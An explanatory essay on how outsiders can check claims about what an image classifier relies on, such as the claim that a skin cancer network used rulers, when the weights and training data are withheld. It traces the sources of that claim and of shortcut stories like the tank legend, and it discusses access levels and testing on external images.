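# Verifying claims about what a neural network relies on when weights and data are withheld

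## What it means for a network to rely on something, and what is withheld

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as benign or malignant. Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Because there are no written rules to consult, much research goes into working out what a trained network uses in a picture to reach its answer. The findings are often repeated as short statements, such as that the network relied on the background or on the shape of the face. One often-repeated claim is that the skin cancer network in *Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues, 2017) treated rulers as a sign of malignancy.

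Someone who has both the trained network and its training images can check a claim about what the network relies on fairly directly, but outsiders usually have neither. A network is withheld if its weights, training images or both are unavailable to the person checking the claim. How much that person can verify depends on what the claim asserts and what kind of access the developers allow.

### How a classifier learns, and where shortcuts come from

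To turn an image into an answer, a network multiplies the pixel values by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function. It repeats these steps layer after layer. Shortly before the end, the network has reduced the image to a list of numbers called its embedding. The last layer uses the embedding to compute a score for each category, usually between 0 and 1. The user may see the score itself or only a label, such as "malignant" when the malignancy score passes a threshold.

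Training sets the weights. A training program feeds in a labelled image, measures how far the scores are from the right answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times over the whole collection. Esteva and colleagues started from Inception v3, a Google network design, with weights already trained on about 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 everyday categories. They continued the training on their own collection of 129,450 skin images, giving the program only pixels and disease labels. The network's embedding has 2,048 numbers.

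Training does not single out the lesion as the part of the image that matters. A cue is any property of an image that could help a classifier decide, whether or not it is relevant to the task, and any cue that helps predict the label also helps lower the error. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training images but is not part of what the classifier is supposed to detect. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many seemingly separate failures of deep learning are symptoms of reliance on shortcuts. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes pneumonia classifiers that relied on hospital identifiers, image classifiers that relied on photographers' tags, and a model of sheet-metal quality that relied on production speed instead of the applied forces.

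### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Claims about cues are often also claims about accuracy, which medical papers report with three standard measures. Sensitivity is the share of malignant lesions that the classifier labels malignant. Specificity is the share of benign lesions that it labels benign. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the classifier labels a lesion malignant. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen malignant lesion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

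Suppose two malignant lesions score 0.8 and 0.4, and three benign ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, sensitivity is 1/2 and specificity is 2/3. The malignant lesion scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one malignant and one benign lesion, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

A classifier can keep some of its ability to rank images after its threshold has become useless. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021) tested a skin classifier, with its threshold already fixed, on new images with more varied skin tones and diseases. Its AUC was 0.65, which is mediocre but better than chance, while its sensitivity was 0.04, down from 0.68 on its original test images. A cue can have a similar effect. If a ruler appeared in every photograph and added the same amount to every score, the ranking and the AUC would not change, but sensitivity and specificity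 could.

### Four claims in one sentence

"The network used the ruler" can mean any of four things:

- Association: the ruler went with the label in the training images.
- Encoding: someone could read the presence of a ruler from the network's internal values.
- Reliance: the output changes when the ruler, and nothing else, changes.
- Contribution: the ruler accounts for the accuracy that the developers reported, or for some stated part of it.

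These are different claims, not one claim at increasing strengths, so evidence for association should not count as most of a proof of reliance. An imaginary case shows why. A clinic collects 100 training photographs, 50 of malignant lesions and 50 of benign ones. A ruler appears in 45 of the malignant photographs and 5 of the benign ones, so someone who looked only for the ruler would classify 90 of the 100 correctly.

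Now let the network begin by cropping every photograph to the lesion, which cuts the ruler off. The association is as strong as before, and no trace of the ruler itself reaches the later layers. (One could still guess fairly well from the internal values whether there had been a ruler, because the diagnosis predicts it. Among the malignant lesions alone, the guess would be no better than always answering "ruler".)

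In a simpler example without cropping, the network reduces each photograph to two numbers. The first, m, is 0.9 for every malignant lesion and 0.1 for every benign one. The second, r, is 1 if there is a ruler and 0 if there is none. If the final score is m + 0 × r, the network encodes the ruler perfectly, but the ruler has no effect on the score. If the final score is m + 0.05 × r, every ruler raises the score, so the network relies on it. The ruler still contributes nothing to accuracy, because malignant lesions score 0.9 or 0.95 and benign ones 0.1 or 0.15, and a threshold of 0.5 separates them without error, with or without rulers.

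A network's predictions may not depend on a feature that an explanation method scores as important. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, trained a network to tell images of a horizontal bar from images of a vertical one. They made 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical bars green, so colour was a good cue but less reliable than orientation, which was always correct. They then flipped only the colour of each test bar. Given enough training data, the network's predictions stayed the same, but TCAV, a popular explanation method that works from correlations, still gave colour an importance score of 1.0 in that network.

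Orientation was a better cue than colour, but that may not be the only reason colour lost. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on data in which several cues predicted the label equally well, and the networks still favoured some cues over others. They attribute this to simplicity: far more of the possible weight settings use cues with short descriptions, so training is more likely to land on one of those. Even a lopsided count of rulers in the training images therefore shows only that a network had the opportunity to use them.

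The usual evidence that a network encodes a property of its input is easy to mistake for evidence that the network relies on that property. Researchers establish encoding with a probe, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as a classifier that learns to predict such a property from the network's internal values. A linear probe makes its prediction by multiplying those values by its own weights and adding a constant. High accuracy means that the values contain the information, but low accuracy may mean either that the information is missing or that the probe is too simple to extract it.

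Finding a quantity at some place in a network does not show that the network uses what is stored there. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that takes three digits, i, j and k, and outputs their sum. It first computes the three values i + j, i + j + k, and k, which the output step multiplies by 0, 1 and 0. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first value, but overwriting that value with anything else would not change the output. The digits affect the output only through the middle value.

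In larger networks, the mismatch occurs in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tests vision transformers on counting objects. These networks cut an image into patches and carry a list of numbers for each patch from layer to layer. In the final layers, a probe could read the count accurately from the patches that held objects, but replacing those patches' values had little effect on the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the values changed the answer, even though a probe could barely read the count from them. A probe's failure to read a cue is therefore weak evidence that the network does not rely on it.

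Contribution is the only one of the four that brings reliance with it. A cue that never moves the output cannot earn any accuracy.

### Measuring reliance

A network relies on a cue, over a stated set of images, if changing the cue and nothing else changes its output. The natural measure of how much is an average of differences. Write f(x) for the network's score on image x, and take n images, each in two versions that differ only in the cue:

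reliance = (1/n) × Σ [ f(xᵢ with the cue) − f(xᵢ without the cue) ]

Goyal and colleagues define the same quantity in the notation of causal inference, as E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]. The "do" means that someone sets the cue by intervention. Comparing images that happen to contain the cue with images that happen to lack it can give a very different result. The imaginary network whose score was m + 0 × r has zero reliance on the ruler, but its average score is 0.82 for photographs with a ruler and 0.18 for those without, a gap of 0.64, because most of the rulers lie beside malignant lesions.

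Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measure reliance on a cue for a single image as the predicted category's score on the original minus its score on a matched image without the cue. They point out that the predicted label need not change. A cue can contribute much of a category's score without determining which category scores highest.

A claim about what a network relies on must specify the images, since the same network can respond to the same cue differently on different images. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues examined five skin classifiers in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, using ordinary photographs and images from a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for skin. Darker pigmentation typically pushed the output towards melanoma, as it would a dermatologist's judgement. The one exception was ModelDerm on dermatoscope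 images, which it was not trained on. The claim that ModelDerm treats dark pigment as a sign of melanoma is therefore neither true nor false unless it specifies the kind of image.

How the set was chosen also matters. Wang and Lu keep only images on which removing the cue lowers the score by more than a threshold. This suits their purpose of following a known effect through the layers, but an average over such a set would be positive by construction and would not show how often the cue matters in general.

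An average can also hide effects that cancel. If a ruler raises the score by 0.2 in fifty close-up photographs and lowers it by 0.2 in fifty taken from further away, the average effect is zero even though the network relies on the ruler in every image. Reporting the spread of the individual differences, or the average of their absolute values, guards against this.

The hard part of the definition is "and nothing else". Goyal and colleagues assume that one can change one concept while leaving all the others as they were, and they note that this may fail when some concepts exclude one another. Their formula also depends on the process that produces the images. For example, a network may respond differently to a picture of a car pasted into a street scene than to a car that drove into the street, with its shadow and reflections, because these are different interventions.

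### What different kinds of access allow

The usual terms for an auditor's access come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). An auditor with black-box access can submit inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal values, and white-box access covers the whole network, including its weights. The paper classes training data, code and documentation separately, as "outside-the-box" access, because an auditor can have the weights without these materials, or the materials without the weights. A slightly finer division is useful for claims about cues.

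| What the outsider has | Association | Encoding | Reliance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paper only | If it reports how often the cue went with each label | No | No | No |
| The training recipe | If the training images come with it | In copies only | In copies only | In copies only |
| Queries that return labels | No | No | Where the cue flips the decision | On the outsider's own images |
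| Queries that return scores | No | No | Yes, on images the outsider can alter | On the outsider's own images, AUC included |
| Embeddings | No | Yes | Not by themselves | No |
| Full weights and data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An outsider with the code, the settings and the training images can train a network, but it will be a different network from the one being audited. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, stress that the same training data or procedure can yield many models, which may differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. They conclude that an auditor should have at least query access, since only tests on the trained network itself yield evidence about it. They compare this to auditing a car, where queries let the auditor crash-test the vehicle and weights also let the auditor inspect every part.

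Casper and colleagues think testing a network only through queries falls well short. Auditors can't try every possible input, so their findings depend on which ones they choose. This objection is weaker for a claim about one named cue than for an open-ended safety audit, because the outsider knows from the claim what to vary. Still, queries can confirm reliance on rulers without showing what else the network relies on.

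An outsider who sees only labels can miss reliance that scores would reveal. In the imaginary network with the score m + 0.05 × r, a ruler changes the score but never the label, so an outsider who saw only labels would find no reliance at all. Contribution is hard to verify whether queries return labels or scores, because the reported accuracy was measured on the developers' own test images. An outsider without those images can measure only how much the cue contributes to accuracy on other images.

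Access to the weights allows experiments that queries cannot replace. Wang and Lu, for example, run two versions of an image through the same network, one with the cue and one without. In the run with the cue, they replace the internal values at the cue's location with those from the other run, one layer at a time, to see how deep in the network this still undoes the cue's effect. Association is a fact about the training images, so checking it requires examining them, even when the weights are available.

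### Why developers withhold, and how often

Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, measured how often researchers release weights. They had a language model follow the code links in papers accepted by five leading machine-learning and computer-vision conferences between 2021 and 2025 and check what was there. For 2025, their counts add up to 3,682 papers with trained weights out of 18,029, or about 20%. The share was highest at CVPR, the main computer-vision conference, at 26%, down from 29% the year before. These figures include theoretical papers with no network to release, so the rate among papers that trained a classifier is probably higher, although a manual check showed that the language model slightly overcounted.

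Medical imaging, where many of the disputed claims arise, has a worse record of sharing. *Availability and transparency of artificial intelligence models in radiology* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the 2022 volumes of five leading radiology journals and found 113 studies that had built a deep-learning model. Thirteen of them (11.5%) had released the model in usable form, and 22% had shared the training code. The journal *Radiology* requires authors to disclose code, and 14 of its 21 deep-learning studies did, but only 2 released a usable model. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* counts 371 studies devoted to explaining classifiers, and even among these, 306 gave no access to their code.

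Publicly available images are even scarcer in some fields. Of 153 studies of AI for cervical cancer in the review *Machine and Deep Learning for the Diagnosis, Prognosis, and Treatment*, 20 described their data as freely available. For skin disease, Daneshjou, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Lack of Transparency and Potential Bias in Artificial Intelligence Data Sets*, estimated that the public could obtain 24% of the roughly 1.07 million images used in 70 studies. Commercial products may come with less information than papers do. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 691 devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. For more than half, they found no statement of even the number of cases used in training.

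Patient privacy is the most obvious reason to withhold images. It is also a reason to withhold weights, because an attacker might in theory use a trained network to re-identify patients in its training data. Lee and colleagues add intellectual property and the rules on medical devices, which can restrict how a model circulates. One group in their sample offered its networks on request, but only to people who signed an agreement limiting their use. Other developers refuse, as DeGrave and colleagues found when they asked for the weights of further skin classifiers. Hicsonmez and colleagues accept that privacy, licences, commercial interests and security sometimes rule out release. They are less persuaded by concerns about competition, because secrecy only briefly delays rivals if the paper gives enough detail to rebuild the system, and a paper without that detail has little scientific value.

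The network of Esteva and colleagues fits this pattern. *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* states that the network's training and test data never became public, and concludes that nobody can reproduce or validate the results. That is a little too strong for the images, because Esteva and colleagues took them from 18 open-access online repositories as well as from Stanford's clinics. An outsider can therefore look at many photographs from the same sources, though not at the ones from Stanford.

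## Tracing a claim back to the people who made it

Before running any test, an outsider can find out who first made a claim about a network and what they based it on. When the network is withheld, this is the easiest evidence to get, and often the only evidence. The outsider starts with a sentence that states the claim, reads the source it cites, then reads what that source cites, and continues until the citations run out or lead to someone who worked with the network. It matters a good deal whether that person tested the claim or only had an impression.

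### Where the ruler claim comes from

The 2017 *Nature* paper by Esteva and colleagues, the obvious place to look, does not mention rulers. Neither does the team's project page, *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer*.

Anyone who cites the paper for the ruler claim is citing researchers who wrote nearly the opposite. Esteva and colleagues made saliency maps, which mark the pixels where a small change would most affect the network's error, for nine example images, one from each of nine disease groups. They concluded that the network "ignores background and healthy skin". Nine images are very few, and the paper doesn't indicate that any of them included a ruler, so the maps are very weak evidence against the ruler claim.

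The training program rotated each picture by a random angle, then cropped it to the largest upright rectangle that fit inside. For a square picture, this keeps between half and all of the area, about 64% on average. The discarded area is at the edges, where many of the rulers probably were, so the same lesion would have appeared in training sometimes with its ruler and sometimes without. That makes the ruler a less reliable cue but doesn't remove it.

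The claim comes from Roberto Novoa, a Stanford dermatologist and co-author of the paper. Later in 2017 he told The Daily Beast that the team had had a problem with rulers. Dermatologists use a ruler when a lesion worries them, and Novoa said they had tended to do so in the team's own data. The reporter gives the effect on the network only in paraphrase, writing that the algorithm was more likely to call a lesion malignant when a ruler was visible.

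In 2018 Novoa told Dermatology Times, in *The artificial brain as doctor*, that when there is a ruler in the image, the algorithm is "more likely to call it cancer", because images with rulers in the team's dataset were on average more likely to be malignant. He offered this as a small example of how bias in the data gets into the results. Neither interview contains a count of rulers or describes a test.

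A letter to the *Journal of Investigative Dermatology* that year, *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* by Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018), also mentioned the ruler. Three of its five authors (Kuprel, Novoa and Ko) had also written the *Nature* paper, so the letter is testimony from members of that team. It is a three-page reply to two other letters, one titled "Automated Dermatological Diagnosis: Hype or Reality?". The abstract mentions opportunities, hurdles and possible pitfalls, but no new measurement.

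### The images and the network

Novoa's explanation joins a statement about the images to a statement about the network, and the two need different evidence.

Novoa's claim that photographs with rulers were more likely to show malignant lesions is a claim of association. There is little reason to doubt him, since he and his colleagues gathered the images and sorted them by disease, and any dermatologist would recognise the reason he gives. But nobody outside the team knows how strong the association was, and "more likely" could describe a weak association or a strong one.

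*Interpretations are useful* (2019) gives figures for other skin cancer networks, trained on images from the public ISIC archive. In what its authors call a very rough count, 13% of the cancerous images and 5% of the benign ones contained some sort of measure. Someone who diagnosed by the ruler alone would reach an AUC of only 0.54 there. The same person would reach 0.90 in the previous section's imaginary clinic, where a ruler lay beside 45 of 50 malignant lesions and 5 of 50 benign ones. Novoa's words are consistent with either case. Esteva and colleagues also drew on the ISIC archive, but we can infer little about their whole collection from this count, because only 3,374 of their 129,450 images were dermatoscope images, the kind the archive supplied.

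The statement about the network is harder to assess. Taken literally, it would be true even of a perfect classifier that did not use rulers. In the imaginary clinic, such a classifier would call 90% of the photographs with rulers malignant and 10% of those without, because those are the shares that show cancer.

It would be better to compare the network's false alarm rates on benign lesions with and without rulers. But a higher rate with rulers still wouldn't show that the network relied on them. If dermatologists measure the lesions that worry them, as Novoa says, then the benign lesions with rulers are the ones that look most like cancer, and a network that used only the lesion would also get more of those wrong.

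It matters how the Stanford team came to believe that the network had picked up on rulers. Someone may have painted the rulers out and watched the scores fall, noticed a run of false alarms with rulers in them, or inferred from the make-up of the images what the network must have learned. Novoa's account is compatible with all three, but only painting out the rulers would have tested whether the network relied on them. The project page lists Novoa under dermatology and pathology, and Esteva and Kuprel under the artificial intelligence laboratory, so he may have been passing on what they told him.

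It is also unclear which network he meant. The *Nature* paper alone involves several, because in cross-validation the team trained on the images nine times, each time leaving out a different ninth. By the 2018 interview, the team was preparing a clinical trial.

It is also unclear which images Novoa meant. The Daily Beast's reporter places the correlation between rulers and malignancy in "the set of biopsy images", while Novoa places it in "our dataset". The difference affects what the claim implies about the network's accuracy. Every test image had a biopsy result, but many training images had only a dermatologist's label. If rulers were also correlated with malignancy in the test images, relying on them could have inflated the reported AUCs, which were all above 0.91. If the correlation held only in the training images, relying on rulers would more probably have lowered the AUCs.

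Outsiders could settle part of this by counting. *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* is wrong to include the test data among what never became public: according to the data statement in the *Nature* paper, the test sets are available from the ISIC archive and the Edinburgh Dermofit library. (Some test images also came from Stanford's hospital, which is not on that list.)

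Despite these gaps, Novoa's account is some evidence. He worked on the project, could ask the people who trained the network, and was volunteering a flaw in his own work. It is reasonable to believe that rulers were correlated with malignancy in the team's images, and that someone on the team thought the network had learned this correlation.

### How the claim changed in the retelling

In October 2019 Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, all Google employees, published a review, *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*. They introduce the ruler claim with "In one study" and cite the *Nature* paper, which has no such result. Their wording more likely came from The Daily Beast's article of two years earlier, which contains the same phrase, "the presence of a ruler correlated with an increased likelihood". If so, the review presented a reporter's paraphrase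 of an interview as a finding from *Nature*.

Kelly and colleagues' next sentence, on surgical skin markings, cites a study that measured how these markings affected a network's melanoma scores. A reader can't tell from the page that this claim is based on an experiment and the previous one on a remark.

By July 2024, a version circulating online had added a scene in which the team notices something odd about the results and finds that it has accidentally trained a ruler detector. Neither of Novoa's interviews contains such a scene. "Ruler detector" is also a far stronger claim than his. He said that a ruler made one answer more likely, whereas a ruler detector would give that answer for every image containing a ruler, whatever the lesion looked like.

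More articles repeating the claim add no evidence for it unless someone has gone back to the network or the images. Without that, all the articles count as a single source, the Stanford team.

### The tank story

Unlike the ruler claim, a much older story about shortcuts seems to have no witness. In a common version, the US Army trains a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network does perfectly on photographs the researchers had kept back for testing, then fails on new ones from the Pentagon. Eventually someone notices that the photographs with tanks were all taken on cloudy days and the rest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

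The writer Gwern Branwen spent years looking for the source and described the results in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. The essay quotes about two dozen versions, and none leads back to a report on the failed network. Tellers who cite a source cite only another recent retelling.

The versions also contradict one another on nearly every detail. When the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart told the story in 1992, the sun was shining on the tanks, but in a 2008 version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, it was shining on the empty forest. Tomaso Poggio of MIT told the *New York Times* in 2017 about a program that sorted American tanks from Russian ones, with no empty forest. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, blamed two rolls of film that had come out of the developer at different brightnesses. In other versions, the tanks are plywood or the cue is the angle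 of the shadows, and the date ranges from the early days of neural networks to the 1991 Gulf War.

Some of the contradictions change the lesson because, as Branwen points out, they involve different faults. In some versions the network fails on photographs from the same shoot that were held back for testing, which means it has probably memorised its training examples. In others it passes that test and fails only on pictures from somewhere else, so it has probably found a shortcut.

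Jeff Kaufman made a similar search in *Detecting Tanks* (2015) and found where one of the changes was made. In their 1992 paper, the Dreyfus brothers introduced the story as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" (connectionism is the study of neural networks). A book that Hubert Dreyfus published the same year contains an almost identical passage but omits the words "the legend of".

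The closest thing to an origin is an email that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin sent to Yudkowsky in February 2013. Fredkin recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier, where a speaker described a network that could detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin stood up and said that the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy day. He suggested that the network might have learned only to tell a bright picture from a dim one. He doesn't mention anyone checking. In Branwen's reconstruction, listeners repeated the remark because it was a good one, people began to state his suggestion as fact, and later tellers made up an ending in which the Army discovers the problem.

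Branwen thinks the talk may have been about work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who built an early tank recogniser at the company Philco-Ford and described it in a 1964 paper. If so, Fredkin's suspicion was probably wrong. A 1962 report from the same group describes a processing step called a Laplacian, which in its simplest form replaces each pixel with four times its own value minus the values of its four neighbours. Make every pixel brighter by 10 and the result gains 40 and loses 40, so overall brightness disappears before the network sees anything. (Shadows would survive this step, so it doesn't rule out every version of the story.)

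The link between Fredkin's memory and this project is a guess. The Army classified the project's final reports, which would have hidden either a failure or a success, although Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method had worked well. After decades of retelling, there is still no one on record who saw a network make the tank mistake, and the one person who claims to be the source remembers asking a question, not seeing it happen. Still, nobody can prove that no network ever made the mistake.

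### A classifier that was bad on purpose

A story can go wrong even when its source is available. The classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow is real, and its makers documented it clearly. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, picked 20 training images by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. "We trained this bad classifier intentionally", they write, because they wanted to find out whether people would notice the fault with the help of LIME, their method for explaining single predictions.

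Retellings usually present the husky and wolf classifier's reliance on snow as an accident. Branwen quotes a 2017 article by Evgeniy Nikolaychuk in which a neural network "obviously" learned incorrectly because the wolves were on snow and the dogs on grass. Branwen corrects the article but also calls the classifier a neural network, though Ribeiro and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a much simpler model, on their 20 images. Kelly and colleagues cite Ribeiro and colleagues for the story and call it a "classic example" of a model that learned the wrong thing, two sentences before the ruler claim. The trade news site HealthExec adds that the AI "stood to give incorrect outputs half the time". That figure has no basis, because a snow detector's error rate depends on how many of the huskies are in snow and how many of the wolves are not.

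The experiment is good evidence that a classifier will rely on snow if every wolf in its training images appears with snow. It provides no evidence of how often researchers build such a classifier without noticing, although most retellings use it to make that point. The difference is clear from the cited paper.

### When authors describe their own data

Authors sometimes disclose enough about their images to undermine their own conclusion. For *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images* (2016), Wu and Zhang trained four kinds of classifier on photographs of 1,856 people, nearly half of them convicted criminals. All four could tell the groups apart, and Wu and Zhang took this as evidence that a computer can infer criminality from a face. But they also reported that the photographs of criminals and non-criminals came from different kinds of source. Cameras, lighting, image compression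 and the occasion for the picture tend to vary with the source, so a classifier might separate the groups without using anything about the faces.

A careful reader could have suspected a problem from the abstract, where Wu and Zhang say they controlled for race, gender, age and facial expression but don't mention the source of the photographs. The agreement of four different classifiers doesn't rule out this problem, because all four learned from the same photographs and could have used the same shortcut. In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, their reply to the critics, they conceded another fault, that taking court convictions at face value was "a serious oversight on our part".

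The difference in sources doesn't show that the classifiers used it, but the objection to Wu and Zhang doesn't require that. They inferred a fact about faces from the classifiers' accuracy, and that inference fails if something other than the face could explain the accuracy. The ruler claim needs more evidence because it is a positive claim about what one particular network did, and the make-up of the images can't establish that.

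### What a usable record contains

An author's statement deserves more weight than a retelling, because the author had access to the network and the images, but less than a reported measurement, which readers can examine for faults. To make that possible, the record has to give at least the person who ran the test, the version of the network, the images, what changed between runs, and the resulting numbers. The version matters because a result from one network may not hold for another. Outsiders later trained DeepDerm to the recipe of Esteva and colleagues, so a result from DeepDerm doesn't establish what the original network relies on.

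A sentence or two would have given readers enough detail to assess the ruler claim. Here is an invented example: "We took the 200 benign test photographs that contained a ruler, painted the ruler out, and ran both versions through the network described in the paper. The average malignancy score fell from 0.31 to 0.24, and 14 photographs changed from malignant to benign." A sceptic could reply that the paint leaves traces, or that 14 in 200 is a small effect. Novoa's remark includes no method or result to dispute, which is one reason articles have repeated it for years without anyone correcting or confirming it.

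An outsider can also write to the authors. According to the *Nature* paper, some of the withheld data may be available on reasonable request, with the hospital's permission. A request for the images might well fail on privacy grounds. The outsider could instead ask for four counts, the malignant and benign training photographs with and without a ruler, which would expose no patient and would replace "more likely" with a figure.

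## Testing the network on images from outside its training source

Query access is enough to test a withheld network on an external test set, meaning labelled images from a source that supplied none of the training images. Running the network shows what it does, whereas documents can show only what it had the chance to learn. If the network's accuracy depended on a cue peculiar to the training source, such as signs that a clinic had measured a suspicious lesion, accuracy should fall on images from a clinic that doesn't make a habit of measuring them.

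Accuracy on images from outside the training source can fall for reasons other than reliance on a shortcut, and a network that relies on a shortcut may not lose any accuracy.

### A worked example with rulers

Suppose a clinic's test images show 100 malignant and 100 benign lesions, with a ruler in 80 of the malignant photographs and 20 of the benign ones. One network classifies a lesion as malignant only when the photograph contains a ruler. It classifies 80 malignant and 80 benign lesions correctly, so its accuracy is 80%. Another network uses the appearance of the lesion, ignores rulers, and classifies about 80% of each class correctly. The two networks have about the same accuracy, sensitivity and specificity.

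At a second clinic, the staff put a ruler beside half of all lesions, whatever they suspect. The ruler network gets 50 malignant and 50 benign lesions right there, which is 50% and no better than chance. Its score would be the same at any ruler frequency, as long as that frequency is equal in both classes. With a ruler in 30 photographs of each kind, for example, it would get 30 malignant and 70 benign lesions right. The lesion network still scores 80%.

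But the second clinic may also use a camera that renders colours differently from anything in the training images. That could lower the lesion network's accuracy, say to 65%, and someone who saw only this drop might wrongly conclude that the network relied on rulers. The ruler network would still be 80% accurate at any clinic that measures suspicious lesions as often as the first one did.

| Test images | Ruler network | Lesion network |
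|---|---|---|
| Original clinic | 80% | 80% |
| Rulers equally common in both classes | 50% | 80% |
| Rulers equally common, unfamiliar camera | 50% | 65% |
| Same ruler habit as the original clinic | 80% | 80% |
| Same ruler habit, unfamiliar camera | 80% | 65% |

In the last row, the network that doesn't use the lesion is more accurate than the one that does. A fall in accuracy therefore isn't enough to establish its cause, and a network may still rely on a shortcut when its accuracy holds steady.

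A network can perform worse even on new images from the same hospital. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a network for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on the original test images and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, collected over a period that ended eleven months later.

### Three skin classifiers on the Diverse Dermatology Images

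Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, tested three skin cancer classifiers on 656 photographs from Stanford's clinics, which they released as the Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI). Every lesion had a biopsy result, 171 of them malignant and 485 benign. (Their 2021 preprint used 440 images, so its figures differ slightly.)

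The team mainly wanted to compare skin tones, which they graded on the Fitzpatrick scale from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). They tried to match each lesion on dark skin (types V and VI) with one on light skin (types I and II) that had the same diagnosis. The two patients had to be of the same sex and similar age, and diagnosed within the same three-year period. This produced 207 images of dark skin and 208 of light skin. The remaining 241 images, of types III and IV, were not matched.

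Daneshjou and colleagues could reach ModelDerm only through its online service, so they submitted the images there and collected the scores in December 2020. They had the weights of the other two classifiers: DeepDerm, which was built with a method similar to that of Esteva and colleagues, and HAM 10000, which was trained on and named after a public collection of 10,015 dermatoscope images. The study did not include the network that Esteva and colleagues had trained, although three members of that team, including Novoa, co-wrote the study.

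The table gives AUCs. The bottom row is for three dermatologists who judged the same photographs. Each photograph's score in that row is the number of "malignant" votes it received.

| | Own test images | All DDI | Light skin | Dark skin | Common diseases | Common, light skin | Common, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
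| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Dermatologists | – | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

All three classifiers did far worse on the DDI images than on their own test images. Reliance on shortcuts could explain the drop, but so could the difficulty of the DDI images. Doctors seldom biopsy a benign lesion unless it worries them, so many of the benign lesions in DDI probably look like cancer. The dermatologists, who can't have picked up the quirks of any network's training images, reached only 0.72, not far above the HAM 10000 classifier. My guess is that difficulty explains a good deal of the drop, but we can't say how much because nobody measured the same dermatologists on the classifiers' original test images.

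HAM 10000 was also at a disadvantage because it was trained only on dermatoscope images, while the DDI images are ordinary photographs, mostly taken with a smartphone held about six inches from the skin.

DeepDerm's performance fell the most, and its drop is also the hardest to explain. Some of its training images came from Stanford, so DDI is not strictly an external test set for it. Daneshjou and colleagues noted in the preprint that this makes differences between sites a less likely explanation for the drop.

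The comparison by skin tone doesn't fully control for diagnosis. When Daneshjou and colleagues couldn't find a match with the same diagnosis, they accepted one from a similar category. They counted 32 uncommon diseases, defined as those affecting fewer than 1 in 10,000 people, among the 48 malignant lesions on dark skin, and 7 among the 49 on light skin. Part of the gap between skin tones may therefore be due to how rare the diseases were.

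Restricting the comparison to common diseases removes the gap for ModelDerm and for the dermatologists. The gap remains for DeepDerm and HAM 10000, but the restricted set has only 16 malignant lesions on dark skin, too few for a precise estimate. HAM 10000's AUC on the dark-skin images in this set is 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.47 to 0.77.

Rare diseases can lower a network's accuracy even when it uses no shortcut, because it was trained on few images of them. The review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes a 2019 contest run by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. The best algorithm's balanced accuracy, which gives each disease equal weight, fell from 82.0% on familiar images to 58.8% on a more varied set. Diagnoses absent from the training images were especially difficult.

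DeepDerm's sensitivity fell from 0.69 on light skin to 0.23 on dark skin, while its specificity rose from 0.38 to 0.68. This means it called about 64% of the lesions on light skin malignant, but only 30% of those on dark skin. Much of the lost sensitivity came from this general shift towards "benign". Reliance on skin colour could cause such a shift, but so could reliance on anything else that varies with it, such as lighting or the mix of diseases.

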